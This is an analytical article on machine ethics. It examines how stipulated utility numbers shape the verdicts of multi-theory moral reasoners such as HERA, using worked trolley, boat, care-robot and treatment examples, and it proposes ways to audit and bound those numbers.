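# How hand-assigned utility numbers shape the utilitarian verdicts of machine ethics reasoners

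## How a reasoner with several ethical theories reaches its verdicts

Machine ethics researchers work between computer science and moral philosophy, building software and robots that take moral considerations into account when they act or give advice. Each designer has to choose a standard of right and wrong from the several that philosophers offer. Consequentialists judge an act by its results. Utilitarians, whose form of consequentialism programmers use most often, hold that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, which a program represents as a number called utility. Deontologists judge an act by rules and duties, and virtue ethicists judge it by the character it displays.

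A multi-theory reasoner is a program that judges the same action by two or more of these theories. Each theory is applied by its own part of the program, called a theory module, or module for short. A module judges an option, which is one course of action open to the agent, together with its outcomes. The module's output is a verdict, usually permissible, forbidden or undetermined. Such programs are still a minority. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) surveyed 48 ethical machines in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* and found surprisingly few that could switch between theories. Some designers who combine theories rank them. In one program in the survey, by Dehghani and colleagues, the highest utility determines the choice only if no sacred value is at stake. Other designers rank no module above the rest.

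HERA, short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", belongs to the unranked kind. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) presents it as a software library, together with IMMANUEL, a robot that runs the library and explains its judgments to people. HERA is a good running example because the paper includes every definition and most of the numbers, and the cases are small enough to check by hand. HERA also stayed in use after the paper was published. *Machine Ethics*, a set of University of Edinburgh course slides, refers students to Python and Prolog versions with extra principles, such as a test for Kant's rule against treating people merely as means.

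Lindner and colleagues give three reasons for equipping a robot with several theories. A plan that passes several tests is likely to be acceptable to more people. A robot whose modules disagree can hesitate, signal its uncertainty and ask a human. And designers can give robots different personalities by giving them different moral views. The review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) reports that some researchers hope one framework can make up for the weaknesses of another. It also warns of cherry-picking, where a designer takes convenient features from each theory and overlooks how they fit into an agent's reasoning as a whole.

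If a robot is designed to hesitate whenever its modules disagree, the disagreement should reflect a real moral conflict. If it results only from a utility number that someone chose with little thought, the fact that the robot stops to ask for help doesn't show that the case is morally difficult.

### The causal agency model

HERA's modules all work from one description of the situation, which its authors call a causal agency model. A designer writes it by hand, and it has these parts:

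- Actions, each of which is either true (the agent does it) or false. Exactly one action is true in each option. Doing nothing counts as an action of its own.
- Consequences, also true or false.
- Structural equations, one per consequence, which state what makes that consequence true. In the trolley case below, "five die := switch not thrown" means that the five die exactly when nobody throws the switch.
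- Intentions: for each action, a list of what the agent means to do or bring about by it. The action itself is always on the list, and the agent can only intend consequences that the action influences.
- A utility function, which assigns an integer to each action and each consequence.

The equations must not make any consequence depend on itself through other consequences. Once the action is fixed, they determine whether each consequence is true.

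The printed definition assigns utilities only to actions and consequences, but the worked examples also assign them to consequences that fail to occur. A companion paper, *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure* (Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues, 2017), defines the utility function to cover consequences that fail to occur as well.

All of these integers are stipulated utilities: numbers for the goodness or badness of an outcome that the designer set and did not measure or derive. The practice is common. Tolmeijer and colleagues list "determining utility" among the standing problems of consequentialist machines, and observe that in simple cases such as the trolley problem designers often just count who lives and who dies. For richer notions like well-being there are measures to borrow, but a different measure can give a different answer. (HERA does have an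 extension in which the robot spreads its belief over several models with different utilities.)

Sharing one model between all the modules is a design choice in HERA, and every module reads the utility numbers in that model. Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, instead start from the premise that each theory needs its own representation of the situation, with numbers for utilitarianism, duties for deontology and character for virtue ethics.

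### Three principles

Under the utilitarian principle, the module adds up the utilities of everything that holds in an option, including the utilities of consequences that fail to occur. An option is permissible if and only if no alternative has a higher sum. Intentions and causes don't affect the verdict, so the module counts the same deaths against an agent who stands by as against one who kills.

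Under the Pareto principle, an option is permissible unless some alternative dominates it. One option dominates another if it has all the other's good consequences, has no bad consequence that the other lacks, and has at least one more good consequence or one fewer bad one. A consequence is good if its utility is above 0 and bad if it is below 0.

Kuhnert and colleagues point out that the Pareto principle generally permits whatever the utilitarian principle permits, but not vice versa. They predicted that moral problems would be harder when the two principles conflict, and asked people to rate the difficulty of several dilemmas. The ratings, which they call preliminary, fit the prediction. Lindner and colleagues cite this result as a reason to implement both principles.

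**The principle of double effect.** According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of a good result when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that result. HERA's authors cite a 1967 essay by the philosopher Philippa Foot. In a passage of Foot's that Women in Parenthesis (2020) reprint in a worksheet, a person strictly intends both the ends and the means of an act, but not the consequences that he merely foresees. HERA turns the idea into five conditions, and an act must meet them all:

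1. The act itself is good or indifferent, so its own utility is at least 0.
2. The agent intends nothing that has a negative utility.
3. The agent intends at least one thing that has a positive utility.
4. No consequence with a negative utility is a cause of a consequence with a positive utility.
5. The utilities of the act's direct consequences add up to more than 0.

Here, one thing causes another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. To test this, the program switches off the supposed cause, leaves the other equations unchanged and checks whether the effect disappears. An act's direct consequences are the ones it causes in this sense.

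Other programmers have implemented the last condition of double effect differently. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes Juno, a re-implementation of HERA that checks this condition by summing all the consequences that hold, whether or not the act caused them. Two implementations of double effect can therefore sum different sets of consequences.

### Three dilemmas with their numbers

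Lindner and colleagues apply the principles to three cases. In the first, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can switch it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In the second, an overloaded boat with four people aboard is about to sink, and the crew can save three of them by throwing the biggest into the sea. In the third, a care robot has to get Mr. Smith, who is elderly and unmotivated, to exercise. The robot falsely tells him that it will end up in the junkyard if it fails, and he starts exercising.

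| Dilemma | Structural equations | Stipulated utilities | Intended result of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley | one dies := switch thrown; five die := switch not thrown | one dies −1, does not die +1; five die −5, do not die +5 | the five do not die |
| Boat | ship sinks := nobody thrown overboard; biggest person dies := thrown overboard or ship sinks; other three die := ship sinks | biggest person dies −1, does not die +1; three die −3, do not die +3 | the three do not die |
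| Lying | false belief := lie; motivated := false belief; exercises := motivated; healthy := exercises | false belief −1; healthy +5, not healthy −5 | Mr. Smith is healthy |

In the trolley and boat cases, utilities are based on the number of deaths, so five deaths are worth −5 and five deaths that do not happen are worth +5. Kuhnert and colleagues, who use the same two models, concede that 0 would also be defensible for deaths that do not happen, since surviving leaves people no better off than they were. They chose positive values because escaping danger seems good, and they add that their findings do not depend on the choice. That may well be right for their paper, but the paper compares only the utilitarian and Pareto principles.

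In the lying case, the −1 for a false belief and the +5 for an old man's health don't come from counting anything. The mirroring is also incomplete, because the absence of health has a value but the absence of a false belief does not. Lindner and colleagues mention that the −1 could instead be assigned to the act of lying itself, as a deontologist might do.

In the trolley case, throwing the switch totals 4, because one person dies (−1) and five do not (+5). Refraining totals −4, because the one does not die (+1) and the five do (−5). Throwing the switch has the higher total, so it is permissible and refraining is forbidden. In the boat case, acting totals 2 and refraining totals −4. In the lying case, the corresponding totals are 4 and −5. The boat and lying totals were calculated for this reference, with 0 for anything that has no published value.

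### The verdicts

Lindner and colleagues report these verdicts:

| Principle | Trolley: throw switch | Trolley: refrain | Boat: throw person | Boat: refrain | Lying: lie | Lying: refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | permissible | forbidden | permissible | forbidden | permissible | forbidden |
| Double effect | permissible | not applicable | permissible | not applicable | forbidden | not applicable |
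| Pareto | permissible | permissible | permissible | forbidden | permissible | permissible |

In all three dilemmas, the utilitarian verdict is to act rather than refrain. The Pareto verdict differs in the trolley and lying cases, where each option spares someone or something that the other harms, so neither dominates. In the boat case, the biggest person dies either way, so refraining spares no one whom acting would harm, and the Pareto module forbids refraining.

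Double effect and the utilitarian principle both permit throwing the switch. The bystander intends only that the five should live, and the death on the sidetrack does nothing to save them, since they still survive if that death is removed from the model. The two principles disagree about the lie. Mr. Smith gets healthy because he exercises, and he exercises because he believes something false, so his false belief, scored −1, is a cause of his health, scored +5. The lie therefore breaks double effect's condition against harmful means, although it meets the other four. If the −1 is on the act of lying instead, the lie fails the first condition.

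The boat result is odd because a principle that people invoke to explain why one may not use a person as a means permits the crew to throw a man overboard. Under the structural equations, the ship would have sunk and the man would have drowned even if the crew had not thrown him, so by the but-for test the act did not cause his death. Getting this verdict required changing only what counts as a cause, not any utility. Some of what looks like a theory's verdict therefore comes from the causal part of the model, which an auditor should keep separate from the utility numbers.

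Lindner and colleagues explain the "not applicable" entries by saying that refraining, as they model it, has no direct consequences for the principle of double effect to test. Yet elsewhere in the same paper they write that double effect permits refraining from the switch and from the lie. The number of conflicts between the modules therefore depends on which reading is used. The table gives no verdict to compare with the utilitarian "forbidden", while the text adds two more disagreements.

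### Theories or numbers?

The stipulated utilities can affect the double-effect module's verdicts as well as the utilitarian module's. Dennis and Fisher found this with a smart home that they had programmed in Juno. The house was on fire, it was dark, and the program had to decide whether to turn on the lights and evacuate. People being safe had a utility of 10, and the lights being on had a utility of −1, to represent the use of resources. The double-effect module rejected the evacuation because a slightly bad thing, the lights being on, was a means to a very good one. People could leave only if they could see, and they could see only if the lights were on. By this reference's own reading of the published model, the −1 also makes the plan violate the condition on intentions, since the designers had listed "lights on" as an intended result of switching them on.

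Given the same numbers, a utilitarian module would have chosen lights and evacuation, which together come to 9, while every other option comes to 0 or less (again this reference's own arithmetic). A log of the two modules would therefore show a utilitarian in favour of saving the family and a double-effect reasoner against it, but hardly anyone would call that a clash between two moral traditions. The developers of Juno could not at first agree on how to repair the model. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on, which would remove it from the chain that leads to safety.

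The lie to Mr. Smith is harder to classify. Many people who accept double effect would object to deceiving him for his own good, so the disagreement with the utilitarian module looks genuine. But the ban on harmful means applies only because a designer gave false belief a negative number, and the utilitarian module approves only because the number for health outweighs it. *A causal modeler's guide to double effect reasoning* (Rothfus, 2025) makes such cases even harder to classify, because in its framework consequentialist and double-effect theories share one decision rule and disagree over what goes into it. When two modules differ in HERA's table, or any table like it, readers therefore need to work out how much of the difference comes from the theories and how much from these numbers.

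## List every number and every rule that reads it

An audit of a multi-theory reasoner starts with a list of the outcomes that have utilities, the number assigned to each, and the modules that use those numbers. The auditor needs this list before anyone argues about whether −1 is the right utility for a false belief. ETHICAA's *Éthique et agents autonomes* (2018), a white paper from a French research project on ethics in autonomous agents, includes similar questions for modellers about which facts describe the situation, which consequences count, and what justifies calling a consequence positive.

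### The inventory

Six questions cover most of what the auditor must record. The model files and code are better sources for the answers than a published paper, which can omit values that the program needs.

1. Which outcomes have a utility? List the options as well, because a utilitarian module compares them and can't choose one that the designer omitted.
2. Whose gains and losses does the model include? One variable may stand for five people, and some designers give certain groups extra weight. The lying model covers only Mr. Smith.
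3. Does the absence of an outcome have a value too? The trolley model scores both a death and its absence, while the lying model leaves the absence of a false belief without a value. So one life makes a difference of 2 between the trolley options, while the false belief makes a difference of only 1 between the lying options, which affects how far each number can move before a verdict changes.
4. What has a utility of zero, and did anyone choose the zero? A blank and a considered judgment of indifference look the same to the program.
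5. Which probabilities does the program use? HERA's basic models contain none, so the trolley kills its victims for certain. Elsewhere a success rate may enter the model as a head count.
6. Does the action itself have a value, apart from its outcomes?

For every number, the auditor should record who chose it, on what grounds, and which rules read it.

Zeros are easy to overlook. In the lying model, exercise has a utility of zero, although Mr. Smith is unmotivated and presumably dislikes it. If the designer recorded that dislike as −1, exercise would become a harmful means to a good end, because it causes health. By this report's own application of HERA's definitions, the double-effect module would then forbid the robot to improve his health through exercise, even by honest encouragement. The same problem arose in Dennis and Fisher's smart home when its designers gave the lights a utility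 of −1.

### What each HERA principle reads

A rule may use only the sign of a utility (positive, negative or zero), or it may use the magnitude as well. The following table is compiled from Lindner and colleagues' definitions.

| Rule | Utilities it reads | Sign or magnitude | Effect of a zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian principle | all consequences in each option, including those that fail to occur | magnitude | adds nothing |
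| Pareto principle | all consequences in each option, including those that fail to occur | sign | neither good nor bad, so no effect |
| Double effect 1: the act is not bad | the action's own utility | sign | passes |
| Double effect 2: no bad intention | consequences the agent intends | sign | passes |
| Double effect 3: some good intention | consequences the agent intends | sign | does not count as good |
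| Double effect 4: no harmful means | pairs of consequences where one causes the other | sign | cannot break the condition |
| Double effect 5: proportionality | consequences the action causes | magnitude | adds nothing, and a total of zero fails |

Only condition 1 of the double effect principle uses the action's own utility. The utilitarian sum, as Lindner and colleagues define it, includes only the utilities of consequences.

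With this table, an auditor can add the last column to the inventory. For the lying model, the result looks like this:

| Item | Stipulated utility | Rules that read it |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | −1 | utilitarian, Pareto, double effect 4 and 5 |
| No false belief | none given | utilitarian, Pareto |
| Motivated; exercises | none given | utilitarian, Pareto, double effect 4 and 5 |
| Healthy | +5 | utilitarian, Pareto, double effect 2 to 5 |
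| Not healthy | −5 | utilitarian, Pareto |
| The lie itself | none given (−1 in the alternative version) | double effect 1 |

The Pareto verdict and the first four conditions of double effect depend only on each number's sign, so an auditor needs to try only three settings per number: negative, zero and positive. The utilitarian principle and the proportionality condition also depend on magnitude, so the auditor needs to test them over a range of values.

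It also follows that the utilitarian module isn't the only one at the mercy of the stipulated utilities. The trolley case shows this well. Kuhnert and colleagues conceded that a death that does not happen could reasonably have a utility of 0 instead of a positive one. If a designer makes that change, the utilitarian module still permits throwing the switch, with −1 against −5, and the Pareto module still permits both options. But the double-effect module now forbids throwing the switch. The bystander intends that the five should not die, and since that outcome is worth 0, he no longer intends anything good, so condition 3 fails. Condition 5 fails too, because the only number left among the act's direct consequences is the −1 for the death on the sidetrack. The same change makes double effect forbid throwing the man off the boat, while the other two modules' verdicts again stay the same. (All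 of these verdicts are this reference's own calculations.)

The choice of how to score survival, which the designers regarded as open, creates two conflicts between utilitarianism and double effect. In both, only the double effect verdict changes. One conflict is in the trolley case, where the reason for permitting the switch is that the one death is only a side effect, and that doesn't depend on how survival is scored.

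Taken literally, HERA's definition of a direct consequence covers only consequences that occur, so it excludes the five avoided deaths. On that reading, the proportionality condition would fail even with the published numbers. The program must therefore count avoided deaths as direct consequences to reach the published verdict. Anyone who re-implements the definitions should check whether their program does the same before comparing results.

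Moving a number can matter as much as changing it. In the alternative version of the lying model, which puts the −1 on the lie itself, double effect still forbids lying. The other two modules do not read the action's own utility, so the −1 no longer affects them. The utilitarian total for lying rises from 4 to 5. The Pareto module, which used to permit both options, now forbids the robot to refrain from lying, because lying has one good consequence and no bad ones and so dominates refraining. This too is this reference's calculation from the printed definitions. A designer who moved the −1 to express a stronger objection to lying would therefore make two of the three modules more favorable to lying.

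Some of the numbers don't affect the verdicts. In the boat model, the biggest person's death has a utility of −1. He dies either way, nobody intends his death, and the act doesn't count as its cause. By this reference's reading, no verdict in the table for the boat depends on that number, and −100 would give the same results. An auditor who knows this can skip the argument about how much his life should count in the model, though the number's lack of effect may be a reason to check the causal equations again.

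### Where other systems get their numbers

In HERA, a designer writes the utilities into each model, whereas Jeremy, a program by Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen, asks the user for them. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) describes Jeremy as an implementation of hedonistic act utilitarianism, which judges each act by the net pleasure it produces. Jeremy uses only that theory, and its developers answered critics of the theory by building a separate program, W.D., around several duties. Jeremy is still a useful comparison because its inputs are explicit.

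For each action, the algorithm needs a list of the people affected. For each person it needs the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure (on a scale from −2 to 2, for example), its duration (in days, for example) and the probability that it will occur. It then calculates:

total net pleasure = sum over all people of (intensity × duration × probability)

In Jeremy, the right action is the one with the highest total. Its inventory is cleaner than HERA's because everyone counts equally, the action has no value of its own, and the probabilities are explicit. But the designers still chose the scale and the multiplication rule. Under that rule, an even chance of an intense pleasure (2) is worth as much as the certainty of a mild one (1) of the same length, which not everyone would accept. Since the estimates come from users, an auditor can't find them in the code, so the inventory has to include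 logs of what people entered. Two users who disagree about how much a person will suffer can get different verdicts from the same program.

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, calculate utilities from smaller numbers. Their framework uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which the designer writes rules and a solver works out which conclusions hold. One part of the framework, a theory of the Good, marks events as good or bad and weighs them. Another part, which can hold several theories of the Right, turns the results into verdicts. The weight of an event's good or bad effect is the product of three inputs:

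- the number of people affected
- the weight of the group they belong to (the paper's example is that saving children may matter more than saving adults)
- the weight of the value or right at stake.

The program subtracts the bad weights from the good ones and adds up the results for everything the action causes. Berreby and colleagues call the choice of weights "nontrivial" and present their method as one of many.

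They also offer two ways to decide what is good, which treat neutral events differently. If the good is a value such as helpfulness, an event that displays neither helpfulness nor its opposite is neither good nor bad. If the good is respect for a right, such as the right to life, any event that involves people and does not violate the right is good, so no event involving people is neutral.

To demonstrate the framework, Berreby and colleagues model a doctor who must choose between three experimental treatments for a disease. Under treatment Gamma, 30 of the cured patients survive only because they receive organs from the 30 who died. Both runs use the same patients and assign a weight of 1 to each patient and to the single value or right.

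| For 100 patients | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cured | 15 | 30 | 50 |
| Killed | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Unchanged | 65 | 45 | 20 |
| Total, if the good is helpfulness | −5 | 5 | 20 |
| Total, if the good is respect for the right to life | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Double effect, helpfulness | forbidden | permissible | forbidden |
| Double effect, right to life | permissible | permissible | forbidden |

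We calculated the right-to-life totals for this report, and they match the published verdicts. Act utilitarianism permits only Gamma when the good is helpfulness, and only Alpha when it is the right to life. The difference comes from patients whose condition doesn't change. Alpha has 65 of them, and they add 0 to its total in the first run and 65 in the second. The change also affects double effect, because its proportionality test uses the same total and an action fails if that total is negative. Alpha therefore goes from forbidden to permissible. Gamma stays forbidden because it kills some patients as a means of curing others, and the test for that uses only the signs of the utilities.

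The inventory shows two more inputs. First, the treatments' success rates enter the model as head counts, so an auditor would find no probabilities, and the doctor acts as if Alpha will cure exactly 15 of 100 patients. Second, one cure offsets one death in the helpfulness run. If a death counted twice as much as a cure, the totals would be −25, −20 and −10 (this reference's calculation), and double effect would forbid all three treatments. Act utilitarianism would still permit Gamma, since the model has no option to withhold treatment.

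Some non-utilitarian rules do not use these numbers. Berreby and colleagues include a plain ban on killing and a version of Kant's rule against using people merely as means. Both rules depend only on what the action causes and, for Kant's rule, what the doctor aims at. They forbid all three treatments in both runs, and changing the weights would not alter that.

### The designers' defence

Designers have a reasonable answer to complaints about made-up numbers. Lindner and colleagues write that the utilitarian principle presupposes a theory of what is good, and that this theory assigns the utilities. On this view, the module derives a verdict from the utilities, and the values in the paper are placeholders that illustrate the definitions. Berreby and colleagues build the same division into their framework, and point out that anyone can replace one part, hold the rest constant and see what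 changes. Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, similarly argues that consequentialist agents in general are given a utility function, and that the designer is responsible for choosing both that function and the method of calculating consequences.

This is a good defence of the definitions, since disliking a −1 is no objection to HERA's utilitarian principle. It is a weaker defence of the verdicts, because anyone who relies on a verdict also relies on the placeholder numbers used to reach it. HERA has a particular problem because its modules share one set of utilities. The theory of the good a designer adopts for the utilitarian module also fixes the positive and negative signs used by the double effect module, whether or not a defender of double effect would accept them.

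Lindner and colleagues have a plan for replacing some of the placeholders. In the extension where the robot spreads its belief over several models, it can learn from people's reactions. Their example robot starts with four models, one for each combination of baking a cake and killing three people being good or bad, and gives each a probability of 0.25. It then observes someone praising a cake and someone condemning a death. It assumes that praise has a probability of 0.8 if the thing is good and 0.2 if it is not, and that these probabilities are reversed for condemnation. After both observations, the robot's degree of belief that the utilitarian principle permits baking is 0.8, and its degree of belief that the principle permits killing is 0.2.

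This is progress on the signs of the utilities, but the robot never learns anything about their magnitudes, because all four models set the cake at 1 or -1 and the deaths at 3 or -3. The numbers 0.25, 0.8 and 0.2 are new and also stipulated, so they belong in the inventory.

Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that, even before assigning utilities, it is hard to identify the consequences or to decide how far into the future and in how much detail to follow them. Some outcomes would have happened whatever the agent did. The lying model stops when Mr. Smith is healthy, and has no variable for what happens if he finds out that the robot lied. A theory of the good can't assign a utility to a consequence that isn't in the model, so a designer can't rely on such a theory alone. Tolmeijer and colleagues also say that summing the utilities may be inappropriate even when every consequence has one.

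The ETHICAA project goes further and warns against quantification itself. A slide in Bonnet (2019), *Ethics and autonomous agents*, gives the advice as "be cautious with quantifications". The project's white paper argues that numbers are tempting because they make a program easier to write. A programmer can use them to rank every choice, or to give one ethical framework a weight of 0.6 and another 0.2. The white paper accepts numbers where the consequences are numerical by nature, such as victims or money. Elsewhere, it argues, a number that rests on no objective reality has no meaning, and the program's choice can be justified only by its having scored highest. It adds that even consequentialists risk comparing things that can't be compared. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, who built the framework with the weights, are among the white paper's writers, which gives the warning some credibility.

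This test seems too strong as a general rule, since people do compare unlike things when they have to, and a rough number at least makes the comparison visible. But it works well for sorting an inventory. The numbers of dead in the trolley case pass, as do the counts of patients cured and killed. The assumption that a cure cancels a death fails, and so do the −1 and +5 in the lying case.

Lindner and colleagues refer to consequentialist philosophers to support giving false belief a negative utility, but they give no source for the size of either number. This omission matters more for the utilitarian module, which needs the sizes of the two numbers, than for double effect, which forbids the lie based on their signs alone.

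## Ask what the numbers measure and set a defensible range for each

A complete inventory shows that five deaths count −5 in the trolley model and a false belief counts −1 in the lying model, but not what one unit of either number represents or why zero is where it is. Those questions come before any argument about whether the −1 should be −2, because a rule can depend on information that the designer didn't put into the number.

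### What a sum needs

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified measurement scales by which changes to their numbers preserve the information they carry. Three of his types matter for utilities.

| Scale | Allowed relabelling | What survives it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any change that keeps the order | which of two things is higher | places in a race |
| Interval | multiply by a positive number, add any number | the order, and how differences compare | temperature in Celsius |
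| Ratio | multiply by a positive number | all of that, plus the zero and ratios | length |

A conclusion is meaningful only if it holds under every renumbering the scale allows. For example, 20 °C isn't twice as warm as 10 °C, because the same temperatures are 68 °F and 50 °F. But the step from 10 °C to 20 °C is as large as the step from 20 °C to 30 °C on both scales.

Utilities on an ordinal scale only rank outcomes, so adding them can't reliably show which option is better. Suppose one option has outcomes with utilities 1 and 4, and its rival has 3 and 3. The rival has the higher total, 6 to 5. But a designer could replace the 4 with a 10 without changing the ranking of the outcomes, and then the first option would have the higher total, 11 to 6. A designer who has only ranked the outcomes from worst to best therefore can't use those numbers in a utilitarian module that adds them.

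The utilitarian module of Lindner and colleagues adds utilities, so it needs at least an interval scale and a common unit, both across people and across kinds of value. Across people, a point must represent the same amount of well-being for everyone. The trolley model achieves this by counting every life once, a widely shared moral assumption. Across kinds of value, one point of false belief in the lying model must be exactly as bad as one point of health is good, but nothing in the model supports this. If one designer scored health out of 5 and another out of 100, and both left the false belief at −1, they would get different totals from the same facts.

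Ranking options by their summed utilities does not require a meaningful zero, as long as every option involves the same people. The zero does matter when options differ in how many people exist. In HERA's trolley model, the five either die or don't in each option. If a designer adds the same amount to the value of dying and the value of not dying, every option's total changes equally and the ranking stays the same.

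### The trolley with its zero moved

The double-effect module is more sensitive to where the zero is set. HERA's trolley model puts it halfway between death and survival, for the one person and for the five. Subtracting 1 from both values for the one person and 5 from both values for the five makes survival neither good nor bad. The right-hand column is this reference's own calculation.

| | Published numbers | Shifted numbers |
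|---|---|---|
| The one dies / does not die | −1 / +1 | −2 / 0 |
| The five die / do not die | −5 / +5 | −10 / 0 |
| Total for throwing the switch | 4 | −2 |
| Total for refraining | −4 | −10 |
| Gap between the options | 8 | 8 |
| Utilitarian verdict on throwing | permissible | permissible |
| Double-effect verdict on throwing | permissible | forbidden |

Conditions 3 (a good intention) and 5 (proportionality) fail, as they did when survival scored 0 and the deaths stayed at −1 and −5. After the shift, the two modules no longer agree, even though the theories, the facts, and how much worse death is than survival have not changed.

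That earlier change also halved the gap between the options, so a critic could say that the designer had lowered the stakes, but this one keeps the stakes the same.

This happens even if the zero moves only two thirds of the way from the midpoint to survival. The death of the one then counts −5/3, and the survival of the five counts +5/3 together. The total is 0, but condition 5 requires a total above 0.

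Kuhnert and colleagues found both 0 and a positive number defensible as the utility of survival. A defender of double effect would probably insist on the positive number, because the principle makes little sense if saving five lives is not a good end. That is fair, but then the choice of zero point has to come from the theory of double effect, and a designer who assigns one set of utilities for all the modules may never have thought about it.

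The module could also avoid the problem by classifying a consequence as good if it is better than its own absence and bad if it is worse. The survival of the five is then worth +10 and the death of the one −2 under both sets of numbers, and the module permits throwing the switch both times. But condition 5 now compares the two options with each other, and its total of 8 is exactly the difference in utility between them. Some defenders of double effect will not want their proportionality test to become a utilitarian comparison.

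The Pareto module falls in between. Its verdicts on the trolley and the boat stay the same as long as zero lies between the value of a death and the value of survival, inclusive. Outside that range it goes wrong. If the three passengers' death scored −8 and their survival −2, the module would count their survival as a bad consequence that refraining avoids, and it would permit the crew to let the boat sink. The following table, compiled for this reference, lists what each rule requires.

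| Rule | Common unit | Meaningful zero |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian principle | yes | no, if every option has the same people |
| Pareto principle | no | only that it lie between an outcome and its absence |
| Double effect 1 to 4 | no | yes |
| Double effect 5 | yes | yes |

### When people's scales only roughly match

Sums of well-being can still rank some options when a point is not worth exactly the same to everyone. In 1970, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proposed a compromise he called partial comparability. The analyst states how far different people's units might diverge and keeps only the rankings that hold under every weighting within those limits.

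Suppose option A gives two people utilities of 10 and 0, and option B gives them 4 and 4. If a unit of the second person's utility is worth w units of the first's, A totals 10 and B totals 4 + 4w, so A has the higher total when w is below 1.5. An analyst who thinks w lies between 0.8 and 1.25 can rank A first without knowing its exact value, since B totals at most 9. If the analyst can only say that w lies between 0.5 and 2, B's total could be anything from 6 to 12, and the analyst can't rank the options.

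The wider the limits on w, the fewer options can be ranked. If w has to be exactly 1, Sen's method gives the ordinary utilitarian answer. If w can be any positive number, one option beats another only when it is at least as good for everybody and better for somebody. HERA's Pareto principle is essentially the same test, applied to consequences instead of people. HERA's Pareto module therefore shows what is left of the utilitarian module when a designer stops assuming a common unit. Of the boat, trolley and lying verdicts, only the boat verdict remains.

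HERA's models don't represent the affected people explicitly, as Lindner and colleagues acknowledge. HERA therefore has no place to record weights like w, so a designer has to multiply them into the utilities by hand.

The same method works for weighing one kind of value against another. In the example of the doctor with three experimental treatments, Berreby and colleagues let one cure offset one death. Anyone who finds that too generous could count a death as one to three times as much as a cure. By this reference's calculation, treatment Gamma then has the highest total throughout the range. If the range extends to five, which treatment ranks highest depends on the weight chosen. At five the ranking is completely reversed, with Alpha at −85, Beta at −95 and Gamma at −100.

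### Counts and official valuations

Sen's method and any test of a stipulated utility need limits. The available sources for those limits differ a lot in quality.

Counts of lives are the best starting point. A count has a true zero and a fixed unit, and the facts usually limit its range. If a trial suggests that a treatment cures between 10 and 20 patients in 100, that is the range for the count. But a utility measures how bad the deaths are rather than how many there are, so a designer who turns five deaths into −5 assumes that all deaths are equally bad and that badness grows in proportion to their number. Both assumptions are easy to defend in a trolley case but harder to defend if the victims are 9 and 90 years old.

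Governments have had to compare different kinds of harm on a single scale for decades. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, gives two examples. The US Environmental Protection Agency uses the value of a statistical life, which it bases on what people would pay to avoid small risks of death. The UK's National Health Service uses the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which weights each year of life saved or lost by its quality. Both measures are documented and have been criticized for years, so they are a much better basis for a range than a programmer's guess. But what people will pay depends on what they can afford, and a price for a small risk spread over thousands of people may not apply to the certain death of one. Neither measure includes a value for being deceived by a robot.

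An auditor should also check what zero means in any borrowed measure. A designer who scores outcomes by the life-years people have left gives death a 0. HERA's ban on harmful means covers only negative utilities, so by this reference's reading, the ban in its double-effect module would not rule out killing one person as a means of saving others. Scoring life-years lost as negative numbers gives death a negative utility and keeps every difference between options the same.

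### Surveys of moral preferences

The obvious way to set numbers for false belief and health is to ask people. Researchers usually show them pairs of cases, have them choose, and work out the weights that best explain the choices. In most of these surveys, researchers ask each question once and assume that people would give the same answer a week later.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested that assumption. They asked online participants which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they stood to gain, their dependents and their weight. Participants answered 60 such questions per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions appeared in every session, with the order of the patients and features varied so that people were less likely to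 recognise the repeats. The researchers analysed the answers of 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

Boerstler and colleagues defined stability as the share of times a person made their more frequent choice between two patients, so the lowest possible score is 50%. In the second study, stability was close to or above 99% for the three easy questions and between 86% and 88% for the three contested ones. Only 5 of the 52 people were perfectly consistent on all six. Earlier work they cite found something similar for trolley-type dilemmas, with 8 to 20% of participants switching sides from one occasion to the next.

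Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature and used those weights to score both patients. The closer the two scores, the less stable the person's answers (a correlation of 0.43 on the contested questions). Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the instability. On the contested questions, people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, and they almost never used the chance to go back and correct a choice.

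This is a problem for anyone who sets utilities by survey, because close calls are where a small change in a utility changes the verdict. A designer should at least ask the important questions twice, some days apart, and treat the spread in each person's answers as the minimum width of the range. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) uses a fuller design with kidney cases, repeating six scenarios within every session so that wavering within an hour can be compared with change over days.

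Disagreement between people is different from one person's wavering. On one of the contested questions, 53% of the answers favoured one patient and 47% the other. More respondents would measure that split more precisely but wouldn't remove it. If a designer averages the answers, the result may match nobody's view, even though its margin of error is reassuringly small. An admissible range should include the positions on both sides.

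Adding up different people's survey weights also tacitly assumes that the weights share a unit. Boerstler and colleagues rescale each person's weights to the same overall length before comparing patients' scores, so a person who cares intensely about who gets the kidney counts the same as one who hardly cares. That's reasonable for their purpose, but a utilitarian module that added up such weights would rely on a unit that the researchers had imposed.

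### Utilities from language models

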